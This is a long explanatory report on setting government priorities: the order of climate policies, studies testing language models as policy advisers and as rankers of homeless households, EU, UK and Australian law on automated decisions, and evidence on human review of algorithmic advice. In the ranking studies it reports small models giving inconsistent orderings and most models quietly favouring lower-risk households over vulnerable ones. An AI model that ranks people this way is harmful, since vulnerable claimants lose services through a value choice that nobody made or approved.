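In climate policy, politics can reverse a ranking based on cost-effectiveness. Many economists think a carbon price, which makes polluters pay for their emissions, is the most cost-effective way to clean up energy systems. But California and the European Union first supported green industries directly. Meckling, Sterner and Wagner (2017), in *Policy sequencing toward decarbonization*, argue that this order creates businesses with an interest in further emissions cuts and makes clean technology cheaper. A wind turbine maker, for example, has good reason to support a carbon price that hurts its coal-burning competitors. The Legal Planet blog post *Step-by-Step* (2024) calls the possible result a "green spiral", in which a growing industry wins support for stricter policies that make it grow further.

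*Sequencing to Ratchet Up Climate Policy Stringency* (Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues, 2018) developed this into a general approach, using Germany and California as examples. According to a summary in Legal Planet, *What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way* (2018), policymakers should identify the barriers to stricter policy in future and choose present policies that will remove them. This reasoning works backwards from the goal, much as dynamic programming does, but without numbers. For Germany, *Overcoming barriers for climate policy*, a statement from the Potsdam climate research institute PIK, recommended closing some coal plants by regulation first and raising the carbon price over the following decade, so that the closures had a lasting effect on total emissions.

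The argument for introducing subsidies before a carbon price depends on how much they raise the carbon price's chance of success. Suppose a carbon price would cut emissions by 100 units a year for the rest of a 20-year period, and the government gets only one attempt to introduce it. If it tries now with a 30% chance of success, the expected cut is 600 units. If it spends five years on subsidies first and the chance rises to 60%, the expected cut is 900 units, plus whatever the subsidies achieve themselves. Leaving aside the subsidies' own effect, waiting is worthwhile if the chance rises above 40%. Like *m*, this change in probability is very hard to measure.

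Starting with subsidies also has drawbacks. Meckling and colleagues warn that companies may capture excessive profits and that a country may become locked into its early choices. Luo, Peng and colleagues simulated the United States in *Modelling the impacts of policy sequencing on energy decarbonization* and found that a government that starts with subsidies still needs penalties of a similar size later. The case for putting subsidies first therefore depends largely on whether they make these unpopular penalties easier to pass.

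The best next step may also change as a policy takes effect. *Phases of fossil fuel decline* distinguishes three phases of moving away from coal. In South Africa, the main risk is that nothing changes. In the United States, it is a backlash from companies and workers, and in the Netherlands, despondence in the regions that lose the industry. Retraining miners might therefore matter more in the United States than in South Africa, even if both governments had the same goal.

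### Why there is so little evidence

Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff (2022), in *Policy sequencing towards carbon pricing among the world's largest emitters*, called sequencing an "influential narrative without much evidence" beyond selected policies, sectors and countries. They examined the G20 economies and 18 other large emitters, and found a consistent pattern of sequences leading towards carbon pricing. This shows that governments often follow such a path, but not that another order would have failed. The more consistent the pattern, the harder it is to test whether another order would work, because fewer countries have tried one.

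There are few comparable policy sequences in the historical record, even in a field as well studied as climate policy. Stechemesser, Menicacci and colleagues (2024) used machine learning to look for large falls in emissions after 1,500 policies in 41 countries, and identified 63 successful interventions. They studied combinations of policies, not the order in which governments introduced them. Five policies can be introduced in 120 different orders, so 63 successes could not include an example of each. Governments also choose their order for reasons that affect the result. A country with strong public support for climate action may be able to start with a carbon price, and that support may explain more of its later success than the order does.

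The same problem affects evidence that one step strengthens another. *Climate policy portfolios that accelerate emission reductions* (2026) reports that climate policies work better where a country has long-term targets and dedicated government bodies. A climate ministry might resemble the identity register, having little effect by itself but a large effect on other policies. But a government that cares about emissions is more likely both to create a ministry and to enforce its climate laws. The study measures mixes of policies, so it does not show whether creating the ministry first would help.

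Local reforms would allow a better test. With 40 similar districts, a government could choose 20 at random to build the register before reform B and have the other 20 start with reform B. Comparing the two groups' benefits in the third year would give a direct estimate of whether 10*m* + 1 exceeds 16. This would not work for a national carbon price, which applies everywhere at once.

Recent machine-learning studies mostly address questions related to the order of policies, not the order itself. West, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Climate Policy*, tried to predict how far 165 European Green Deal policies had progressed from announcement to adoption. Such predictions could help a government judge which proposals are likely to stall, but not which to introduce first. Kübler (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Compute Constrained Optimal Carbon Tax Rules*, searched for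 the best way to set a single tax over time in a simulated economy. A simple tax that rose with cumulative emissions improved welfare by 0.42%, and more complicated versions improved it by only 0.45%.

One study, *Evaluating climate-related financial policies’ impact on decarbonization with machine learning methods* (2025), addresses order directly. It covers rules that steer banks and investors towards cleaner projects in 87 countries from 2000 to 2023. The study includes a "Policy Sequencing Score", which SUERF's *Evaluating climate-related financial policies with machine learning* describes as a measure of how closely a country's policies match global best practice. A link between the score and lower emissions would suggest that countries following the recommended pattern do better, but it would not be a comparison of different orders. The study also uses a technique that divides a model's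 prediction among its inputs. This can show how much the prediction depends on the score, but not whether changing the order of policies would reduce emissions.

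## Language models as advisers on priorities

A language model can answer a question about priorities within a minute, given only the typed question and a list of programmes. Policy Priority Inference requires years of indicator and budget data to rank priorities, and a planner looking for the best order of reforms has to build a simulation first.

Governments can use language models for four kinds of work that affect priorities:

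- *Gathering and summarising evidence*, such as finding what members of parliament have said about flood defences. This is decision support.
- *Grouping citizens' views*, such as sorting thousands of letters by subject. This is also decision support.
- *Drafting options*, such as proposing ways to shorten hospital waiting lists. This is decision augmentation.
- *Ranking options or people*. This is decision augmentation if a person chooses from the whole list, but comes close to automation for anyone below a cut-off whose case nobody reads.

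A language model's good results in one kind of work are weak evidence that it will do well in another. An official can check a summary against the original document, but has no similar reference for checking whether clinics should rank above flood defences.

### Searching debates and sorting replies

The British government has built tools for searching evidence and for grouping views. Parlex, its research assistant, covers decades of parliamentary debates. It could misreport a speech, which an official can catch by checking the parliamentary record, or miss a relevant one, which she has no way to notice. The French finance ministry's error rate for summaries doesn't indicate how much a search tool would miss, because the ministry already had every amendment it needed to summarise.

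Consult sorts replies to public consultations into themes. The Scottish Government used it on a consultation that drew more than 2,000 replies about cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. In May 2025 the British government reported that its results were nearly identical to those of officials.

Software can sort most consultation replies correctly and still make a serious mistake. Suppose 20 of 2,000 replies come from nurses who report infections from the same product. Software that files all 20 under "other" can still sort 99% of the replies correctly. Even perfect sorting shows only how many people raised a point, and those who answer consultations aren't a random sample of the public. If a minister treats the most common themes as the most urgent, she is using the software to rank problems by how many replies mention them.

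### What models know about policy

*PolicyLLM* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on roughly 21,000 questions about Chinese and American federal policy. The table gives the average share of correct answers, calculated from the paper's results for each model.

| Type of question | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, such as the date of a policy | 51% | 54% |
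| Understanding, such as whose interests a policy serves | 58% | 63% |
| Application, such as a calculation under a policy's rules | 74% | 70% |

The models did best when a question gave them concrete conditions. They were much worse at recalling facts, so an official should give a model the relevant documents instead of relying on what it learned in training. The figures for applying knowledge are less certain because language models graded the open-ended answers. Newer models may do better.

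Even a higher score would be little evidence that a model can advise well on priorities. Bao and colleagues could mark the answers because each question had a correct or reference answer. The question of whether roads should get money ahead of clinics has no such answer, because it depends on how much the government values each.

### Drafting proposals

Ke, Zhou and Zhao (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Become Policy Refinement Partners?*, compared policy recommendations by researchers with those that language models drafted from the same evidence. They took ten papers from a leading Chinese journal on social security, removed the recommendations, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 write new ones. Three experts ranked the three sets of recommendations for each paper without knowing who or what had written them. DeepSeek-R1 came first for nine papers and the human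 researchers for one. GPT-4o came last for nine.

This is a good result for DeepSeek-R1, but the test left out much of a researcher's work. The models received a finished analysis of each problem and only had to write the recommendations. The way the human proposals were prepared may also have weakened them. Ke and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 to condense the researchers' paragraphs into bullet points, to match the lists that models tend to write. Independent experts checked that the bullet points kept the original meaning, but the judges still saw a shortened version of the human work, partly in the winning model's words.

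The judges praised DeepSeek-R1 for proposing specific measures and numerical targets. They found it weaker than the researchers on cost, risk and ease of implementation, which a finance minister would need to know before comparing proposals. Each set of proposals dealt with a single problem, and nobody asked which of the ten problems the government should tackle first.

*Report-based Recommendations for Policy Making and Agency Operations* (Edwards, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar task with 110 British and American reports on care homes, foster care and serious incidents involving children. People picked out the relevant evidence, and the models turned it into recommendations. Experts judged about 60% of GPT-4o's recommendations practical enough to act on. The study gives no equivalent figure for the recommendations in the original reports, so it is hard to tell whether 60%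 is good.

A care manager could use such recommendations as first drafts. But the child protection reports averaged seven recommendations each, and a manager who can carry out only two has to choose which. The experts rated each recommendation separately, so their ratings don't show whether a model could help with that choice.

### Predicting who joins a pension scheme

To rank programmes, a government also needs to predict what each would achieve. *Can Large Language Models Anticipate Behavioral Responses to Social Policies?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied Chinese workers without a regular employer. They can join a cheap pension scheme for residents, join a more generous one for employees but pay the whole contribution themselves, or stay out of both.

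The researchers trained a specialised model, FlexPension-LLM, and tested it on 2,350 respondents to a 2019 survey whose answers they had set aside for the test. It scored 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and false predictions. The general-purpose model Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.94, a difference that could be due to chance. Some newer models did worse, with GPT-5.6 Sol scoring 0.82 and Claude Sonnet 5 scoring 0.80. On four other surveys, FlexPension-LLM's average score fell to 0.75.

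The study is more relevant to ranking policies than the drafting tests are, but it does not test whether models can predict how people respond to a policy change. The models predicted who belonged to a scheme under existing rules, and they could see each person's past contributions. Someone who has paid in for 14 years without a break will probably keep paying. A government considering halving the minimum contribution would want to know how many people who had never paid would join. Researchers could test whether a model can predict this by giving it only data from before a real reform and comparing its predictions with later enrolment.

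Comparisons of language models should include a conventional statistical model. Li and colleagues ranked 18 language models but no conventional model, so their ranking does not show whether a language model predicts enrolment better than a much cheaper method.

### Ranking homeless households

*Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) tested ranking directly, although it ranked people rather than programmes. It used real assessments of 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people who needed homelessness services in St. Louis between 2021 and 2024. The city had scored these households with a questionnaire called VI-SPDAT, which adds up points for vulnerability, and with a second score for medical frailty. Caseworkers use such scores but can depart from them.

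The records were confidential, so the researchers used only models that could run on their own computers. They chose a Llama model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and a DeepSeek model with 7 billion, both small by 2025 standards.

Language models are unreliable at ranking hundreds of cases at once, so the researchers showed the models two households at a time and asked which should get transitional housing, a scarce long-term service, and which should get emergency shelter. The 325 single adults form 52,650 possible pairs, and the models compared a random 40% of those pairs, about 21,000.

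A method called Rank Centrality turned these choices into a ranking. It works as if a token moved at random between households, tending to move towards those the model preferred, and it ranks highest the households where the token spends the most time. A household therefore gains more from beating one that often wins than from beating one that usually loses.

The researchers ran the whole procedure twice with each model. They used Spearman's correlation to compare rankings, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

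| Comparison | Single adults | Families | Young people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama's two runs | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| DeepSeek's two runs | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Llama and VI-SPDAT, each run | −0.18, −0.19 | −0.07, −0.20 | −0.15, −0.16 |
| DeepSeek and VI-SPDAT, each run | 0.12, 0.07 | 0.22, 0.17 | 0.06, 0.04 |

DeepSeek's two rankings of the young people had almost nothing in common, so a teenager's place in the queue would have depended on which run the office used. The study doesn't report a correlation between the two models' rankings. But Llama's rankings correlated slightly negatively with the official score in all three groups and DeepSeek's correlated slightly positively, so the choice of model could also move a household up or down. Neither model agreed closely with the frailty score.

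Researchers have criticised VI-SPDAT for bias and for oversimplifying people's needs, so a ranking that disagrees with it is not necessarily wrong. The instructions also mentioned both "household need and available resources" but did not require the models to put the most vulnerable household first. Neither point explains why the same model produced such different rankings from the same instructions.

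Pokharel and colleagues also compared the rankings with what happened to the households. Among the single adults, 68 received an intensive service. Given a random recipient and non-recipient, VI-SPDAT ranked the recipient higher about 69% of the time, Llama 62% and DeepSeek 51 or 52%, compared with 50% expected by chance. For families and young people, neither the official scores nor the models did much better than chance.

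With only 68 recipients, the gap between 69% and 62% could be due to chance. Caseworkers could offer only the housing available at the time, so their allocations are an imperfect record of whom they considered most in need. The study's evidence that the models were inconsistent is much stronger than its evidence about which ranking was best.

### Testing a ranking for consistency

A follow-up paper, *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026), tested Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models on ranking households for homelessness services and patients in emergency departments. It distinguishes two kinds of inconsistency. A model may contradict itself within one run by putting household A before B, B before C, and C before A, which no ranking can satisfy. It may also produce different orders from one run to the next.

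The coefficient of consistency measures the circles within a run:

*ζ* = 1 − *T*/*T*ₘₐₓ

*T* is the number of circles of three, and *T*ₘₐₓ is the largest number possible for that many households. For five households *T*ₘₐₓ is five, so a single circle gives a *ζ* of 0.8. To measure consistency between runs, the researchers counted the pairs of households that appeared in the same order in both rankings.

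A model can pass one test of consistency and fail the other. For example, a program that shuffled the households each morning and answered from that order all day would never contradict itself within a day, but its ranking would change the next morning. In the follow-up, Llama was the most consistent within runs and Qwen the most consistent between them, so an office that measured only one kind of consistency could choose a model that did badly on the other.

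In simulations, collecting more comparisons made the final ranking more stable but did not reduce the rate of contradictions. Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge that neither test can detect a model whose bias is perfectly consistent. Larger and newer models may be more consistent than the small ones in the St. Louis ranking, and an office can check this on its own cases before relying on one.

### How advice can mislead

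Well-written advice can contain a value choice that nobody made deliberately. *Street-Level AI* also tested eight models, including larger ones such as GPT-4, on ten pairs of households from public data. When the models saw only each household's predicted risk of becoming homeless again, GPT-3.5 nearly always gave the better service to the household at higher risk. The other seven favoured the household at lower risk. There are arguments for helping the people in most danger and for helping those most likely to do well, but American homelessness services have adopted the principle of putting the vulnerable first. A city that replaced GPT-3.5 with one of the other models could reverse that policy without a vote.

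A language model's draft can also make choices about who gets priority easy to miss. For delivery riders, a DeepSeek-R1 draft proposed a points scheme that would reward social security contributions with priority for school places and public housing. The draft described this as an incentive, but riders who could not afford the contributions might have to wait longer for a school place for their children. It also called the fiscal cost "controllable" without giving a total. Before comparing such proposals, an official should write down who would lose from each one and what it would cost.

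The wording of a question can also change the answer. Edwards and colleagues found that instructions written by experts mostly produced higher-scoring recommendations than generic ones. In the pension study, more detailed instructions cut the errors of one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 468 to 246 in 2,350 cases. They added provincial pension rules and calculations of what each worker could afford, so much of the gain probably came from the extra information. A minister who saw only the answers could not tell which instructions produced them.

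This sensitivity to wording is especially awkward for rankings. An official who expects clinics to come first may keep rephrasing the question until they do, perhaps without noticing that she stopped as soon as she got the answer she wanted. Setting the wording in advance and saving every version would make this easier to detect.

Coverage of countries and groups is also uneven. Across all question types, the models in *PolicyLLM* averaged 62.4% on American policy and 61.0% on Chinese policy, a small gap, and the Chinese model QwQ-32B did seven points better on China. But both countries publish a great deal about their policies, so the result is weak evidence of how well models would answer questions about Malawi's health system. Ke and colleagues attribute DeepSeek-R1's lead over GPT-4o partly to Chinese training data. This is plausible, but the models differ in other ways, and the study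 did not test the effect of the data separately.

Gaps in the records can affect individuals too. In St. Louis, unanswered questions influenced some rankings of families and young people. A person may refuse out of fear to answer a question about drugs or abuse, and a model may then move her up or down the list for a reason that no policy mentions.

Heavy use may also weaken the skills that officials need to catch these errors. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) warns that policymakers' analytical and drafting abilities may decline, and that departments may come to depend on systems they don't control. The paper describes these as risks and does not measure them. If analysts stop reading consultation replies, for example, after a few years nobody in the department may know the subject well enough to notice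 that the infections are missing. Automation bias would make such omissions even harder to catch.

### Checking the CRAFT principles

Fourie and colleagues propose five principles for policymakers who use language models: control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency. They pair each principle with a practice but do not say how to test whether a department follows it, so the checks in the table are additions to their proposal.

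| Principle | Practice | Possible check | What the check could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Decide what the model is for, choose it deliberately and stay able to work without it | Analyse one consultation a year by hand | A gradual loss of judgement in other work |
| Rigour | Verify output against original sources and expert judgement | Trace 50 random claims to their sources | Evidence that the model left out |
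| Accountability | Name a person who answers for each decision | Look for the name in the file | Whether that person examined the advice |
| Fairness | Find out who is under-represented and add other sources | Compare the model's themes with a hand-read sample from each group | Groups that sent no replies |
| Transparency | State where and how officials used the model | Compare the statement with saved questions and answers | Use on a private account |

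Accountability and transparency are the easiest to check because they leave written records, such as a responsible person's name or a disclosure of AI use, but these records show only that someone completed the paperwork. Fourie and colleagues followed their own advice by disclosing that a language model had written the first draft of their summary table.

Checks on rigour are more informative because they produce an error rate, but a small sample leaves considerable doubt about that rate. If all 50 claims in a sample are correct, the true error rate could still be about 6%, so a department that relies on thousands of summaries needs a larger sample. Fairness is the hardest to check because officials have to look for people and arguments that may be missing from both the model's output and their own files.

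None of the five practices specifically requires officials to run a ranking more than once or state the weights behind it, so a ministry could follow them all and still get a different order of programmes the next day. Testing for this would take little work, since ten programmes form only 45 pairs. The ministry could write down its objective and weights, then ask the model about every pair several times, changing which programme it names first. If clinics come first in some runs and seventh in others, ministers should not use the ranking to set the budget.

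## Human review: what the law requires and what experiments find

When software makes a wrong decision about someone, the usual legal safeguard is a person with the power to change it. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the idea to a 1978 French law that stopped courts from relying solely on automated processing when a ruling involved judging someone's behaviour. The European Union adopted a broader rule in 1995, which Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced in May 2018.

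### When Article 22 applies

Article 22 restricts decisions about a person that are based solely on automated processing and have a legal or similarly significant effect. Refusing a social benefit has a legal effect. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a similarly significant one. The restriction applies whether the software uses fixed rules or a neural network.

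Most of the difficulty is in interpreting the word "solely". Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2017, a token review does not count as human involvement, so having an official click "approve" 500 times a day would not be enough. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider the relevant data. This is the idea of *meaningful human involvement*, which also requires that the reviewer have enough time to reach a different result.

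There are three exceptions. An organisation may automate a significant decision if a contract with the person makes this necessary, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it. In the first two cases, the person has a right to human intervention, to express a view and to contest the decision. Governments will mostly rely on the third exception, for which Article 22 requires "suitable measures" to protect people but does not specify what those measures are. A claimant's right to have an official look at her case may therefore depend on her country's benefits law. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data such as health data, which matters for disability benefits.

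The authorities also read Article 22 as a ban, which applies whether or not anyone complains. The European Commission later tried to change this reading, according to Rijo. If Article 22 were instead only a right that people had to invoke, an agency that automated 100,000 refusals might need to review only the few thousand that people knew how to challenge.

### Scores that count as decisions

In the SCHUFA case, a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. On 7 December 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that calculating a score is itself a decision when lenders draw strongly on it. Otherwise the woman could have been left without an explanation, because the lender could not explain the score and SCHUFA would not have had to.

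The same gap can arise in government when a tax office scores people and a benefits office acts on the scores. The court did not set a percentage at which reliance becomes strong. If the benefits office stopped payment in 98% of high-scoring cases, the tax office would have trouble arguing that its score was only information. At 40%, the argument would be much stronger, though a court would still want to know what the officials did with the other evidence.

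In the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case, decided on 27 February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation she could understand of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must submit the claim to an authority or court, which decides how much she may see.

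The court suggested that it may help to tell people how different data would have changed the result. In the earlier housing example, the office could write: "We used one month's pay of 2,200 euros and awarded you 240 euros. If we had used 1,600 euros, we would have awarded you 400 euros." The mother could then see that her holiday pay had caused the difference, without knowing anything about software.

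Regulators have started to enforce Article 22 with large fines. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million for automatically suspending drivers with low ratings or suspected of fraud, according to Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026). Uber permanently deactivated the accounts of drivers whose ratings stayed low. Uber has appealed the fine. A public agency that suspends payments when a system flags possible fraud is doing something similar and should expect regulators to ask the same questions.

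### The AI Act's duty of oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to assess whether people qualify for essential benefits. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. She should also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which Article 14 mentions by name. Agencies that use these systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

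This duty is broader than Article 22 because it applies even when an official makes the final decision, but it covers fewer kinds of technology. According to its preamble, the AI Act should not cover systems that only carry out rules written by people, so it would probably not have covered the averaging in Robodebt. Overseers who know about automation bias may still be swayed by it, and Article 14 does not require an agency to measure how many mistakes they catch.

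Article 14 does not yet bind the agencies described here. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for these high-risk uses to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### Britain and Australia

Britain has loosened its version of the rule. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 in British law with Articles 22A to 22D. A decision now counts as solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging this has to consider how far the decision depends on profiling. Organisations may automate significant decisions if they tell people about them and let people contest the result and obtain a human review. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from a general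 prohibition to a more permissive framework. The new rules have applied since 5 February 2026 and do not cover earlier decisions.

The main effect is to move human review from before the decision to after it. Suppose an agency wrongly refuses 1,000 people, and 100 of them ask for a review. Even if reviewers correct all 100 cases, the other 900 people remain wrongly refused. A reviewer who checked each refusal before it took effect would do better by catching just 11% of the mistakes.

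Australia has no general law on automated decisions. The Attorney-General's Department, in *Use of automated decision making by government*, counted 46 pieces of legislation that authorise them, not all of which include safeguards. iTnews reported that the Attorney-General is to develop a single framework, which the Robodebt inquiry recommended in 2023. Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* (2026) reported that the government had not said by 5 November 2026 when it would publish a draft.

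In the meantime, parliament examines each bill separately. OPC's *Automated decision making* (2026), guidance for the officials who prepare legislation, warns that Senate committees will check whether a system would make discretionary or evaluative decisions, and whether it would apply fixed criteria to cases that deserve individual consideration.

Independent MP Kate Chaney's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* would require human oversight and a power of override for high-risk decisions across the federal government. She points out that the government's late remedy for the aged care tool covers only "clearly incorrect" results, and only in aged care. The lower house was still considering the bill in November.

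| Rule | Main requirement | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR, Article 22 | No significant decision by software alone, with three exceptions | In force since 2018 |
| EU: AI Act, Article 14 | People must be able to oversee high-risk AI effectively | Applies to benefits systems from 2 December 2027 |
| UK: Articles 22A to 22D | Automation allowed with safeguards, and tighter limits for sensitive data | In force since 5 February 2026 |
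| Australia: privacy law | Organisations must disclose certain automated decisions | Applies from 10 December 2026 |
| Australia: general framework | Not settled | No date for a draft |

The Australian disclosure duty covers both agencies and companies, according to MinterEllison's *OAIC seeks feedback on automated decision-making* (2026). It should help people find out that software was involved, which they need to know before they can ask anyone to review the result.

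These rules do little to regulate how governments set policy priorities. If a finance ministry's model ranks rural clinics below a motorway, thousands of patients may have to travel further for treatment. But the ministry has not made a decision about any one of them, so they have nothing to contest under Article 22. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes eligibility for benefits but not dividing a budget. People who lose out from a ranking of programmes have to rely on parliament, auditors and elections.

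### Following advice too much or too little

For individual decisions, the legal safeguards work only if reviewers notice mistakes. Reviewers can leave the system's mistakes in place because they trust it too much (automation bias), or add new ones by rejecting its output even when it is right (algorithm aversion).

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three experiments in the Netherlands on how people use algorithmic advice. Participants made a decision about school staff using a prediction and other evidence that contradicted it. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. If people were especially inclined to trust machines, the first group should have followed the prediction more often.

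Participants did not trust an algorithm more than an expert in the first experiment, which had 605 participants, or in the two that followed. This does not show that people review advice well, because a reviewer who trusted both too much would also show no difference between them.

The second experiment, with 904 participants, also tested *selective adherence*, which means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. People were more likely to act on a negative prediction about someone from a minority group, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. This is a serious problem for human review, because reviewers can introduce a disparity that the model did not have. For example, an unbiased model might wrongly flag 100 foreign-born and 100 native-born claimants, and reviewers might then accept 90 flags in the first group but only 60 in the second.

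The third experiment used 1,345 civil servants and found no selective adherence. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but civil servants may also differ from the public in other ways, and nobody can rerun the experiment without the scandal to check. If the scandal does explain the result, officials may become less alert as they forget about it.

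*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports a more recent American experiment, which compared members of the public with cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. In both groups, significantly more people rejected correct advice than followed incorrect advice. Of 1,592 members of the public, 143 (9.0%) followed incorrect advice, as did 3.9% of the cadets.

The 9% is a share of all participants, including those who received good advice. If half the advice had been wrong, the public would have followed about 18% of the wrong advice. The results also come from a single exercise, which gives boredom and habit little time to develop. An official might see 80 recommendations a day, nearly all of them right.

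### How a careful reviewer can add errors

A reviewer who catches many mistakes can still make the overall results worse. Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong ones that the reviewer corrects, and *s* the share of right ones that she spoils. Review reduces the number of errors only if:

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *s*

Suppose a system makes 10,000 recommendations and 500 are wrong. A reviewer corrects 40% of those, which removes 200 errors, but she also wrongly changes 3% of the 9,500 correct recommendations, which adds 285. The total rises from 500 to 585. If 1,500 recommendations had been wrong, the same reviewer would have removed 600 errors and added 255. Review therefore gets harder to justify by accuracy alone as a system improves, because the reviewer has fewer errors to correct and can wrongly change more correct recommendations.

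The errors may not be equally bad. If the 200 corrections give families back their income and the 285 new mistakes are small overpayments, the review is probably still worthwhile.

Research on people working with AI is consistent with this arithmetic. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved a decision. The combination tended to beat both when people were better at the task than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

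An average over 106 different experiments is weak evidence about any particular office, and many of the tasks were short exercises with nothing at stake. But the result is evidence against assuming that a person and a system together must do better than either alone. A government that adds a reviewer to an accurate system needs some reason to believe that the reviewer has knowledge the system lacks.

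Reviewers can differ widely in how well they override an algorithm. In one American court system, bail judges received an algorithm's recommendation on whether to release a defendant before trial, and could override it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, estimated that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The remaining 10% did better, and were more likely to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked.

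### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Child protection provides the best evidence from real government work. American agencies receive about four million reports a year of possible abuse or neglect, and staff have to decide within minutes which families to investigate. They sometimes leave a child in danger or send an investigator to a family that has done nothing wrong.

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, uses a statistical model to score these reports. The county investigates the highest-scoring reports by default, and staff need a supervisor's approval not to. For a time, a technical fault made the system show some wrong scores, which accidentally tested whether staff could tell when the system was wrong.

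*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) compared the scores staff saw with the scores the model should have produced. Staff changed their decisions after the tool arrived, so they did not ignore it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They could do this because they also had the caller's account and the family's records. The study did not assign the errors at random, so it is weaker evidence than a trial, but the pattern is hard to explain unless staff were using their own judgement.

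Their judgement also affected racial disparities. Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, estimated that the Allegheny model alone would have produced a 20% gap between the investigation rates of Black and white children. With staff making the decisions, the gap was 9%. A smaller gap doesn't establish that staff investigated the right families, though; to judge that, researchers need to know what happened to the children afterwards.

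### A randomised trial in Colorado

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) report a randomised trial that ran in a Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to discuss new reports, and they investigated around 30% of them. The team could see a score from 1 to 20 for about half of the households, chosen at random, and no score for the rest.

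The score came from a form of logistic regression, a conventional statistical method, trained on about 500,000 past cases. It estimated how likely the child was to enter foster care within two years, from less than 0.5% at a score of 1 to 48% at a score of 20. It relied mainly on the family's history with child protection and did not use the new allegation. The score was decision support that the teams did not have to consult, but they recorded it in at least 73% of the cases where they could.

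To measure harm, Grimon and Mills used statewide hospital records, which neither the model's developers nor the social workers had. Their main measure combined six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment, such as injuries and exposure to drugs. Access to the model's score reduced this measure by 0.05 standard deviations. For comparison, it was 0.46 standard deviations higher for children who entered foster care during the trial than for other children.

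| Outcome | Without the score | Effect of the score | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined measure of harm (standard deviations) | 0 | −0.05 | 0.046 |
| Injury admissions per 1,000 children | 166 | −34 (21%) | 0.068 |
| Children with the worst 1% of harm, per 1,000 | 15 | −9 (60%) | 0.004 |

The *p*-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the score had no effect. For the reduction in injuries, it is just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The evidence for a reduction in the most severe harm looks much stronger, but Grimon and Mills did not plan that comparison before the trial, and researchers who look at many outcomes will sometimes find a striking result by chance. The trial provides good evidence of some benefit but only a rough estimate of its size.

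The teams investigated the same number of families but chose different ones. Oddly, they did not investigate high-scoring children more often than before. Investigators found injuries in about 11% of the children they investigated, up from 6%. The children the teams decided not to investigate later came to less harm than similar children in the group without scores.

The score seems to have helped by quickly summarising the family's history, which left teams more time to think about the new allegation. According to the meeting notes, teams with the score were about 7% more likely to mention siblings or custody, and also more likely to discuss whether something had changed in the family. Almost all the benefit came in difficult cases, such as those with uncertainty recorded in the notes. The trial did not compare the real score with a meaningless one, so some of the benefit may have come simply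 from a reminder to consider the family's past.

Grimon and Mills could not test whether the algorithm would have done better without the social workers, because state law required staff to investigate some allegations whatever the score. They instead calculated what might have happened if the county had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. They assumed, in the algorithm's favour, that skipping an investigation the workers had carried out would not have left any child worse off.

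Even so, the workers with the score did slightly better than the algorithm alone under realistic assumptions about the effects of an investigation. The difference could have been due to chance, so the abstract's claim that the combination "would outperform" automation is too strong when applied to children's health. The evidence on equal treatment is stronger. The algorithm alone would have investigated significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than the workers did on their own, with no sign that this would have prevented more harm.

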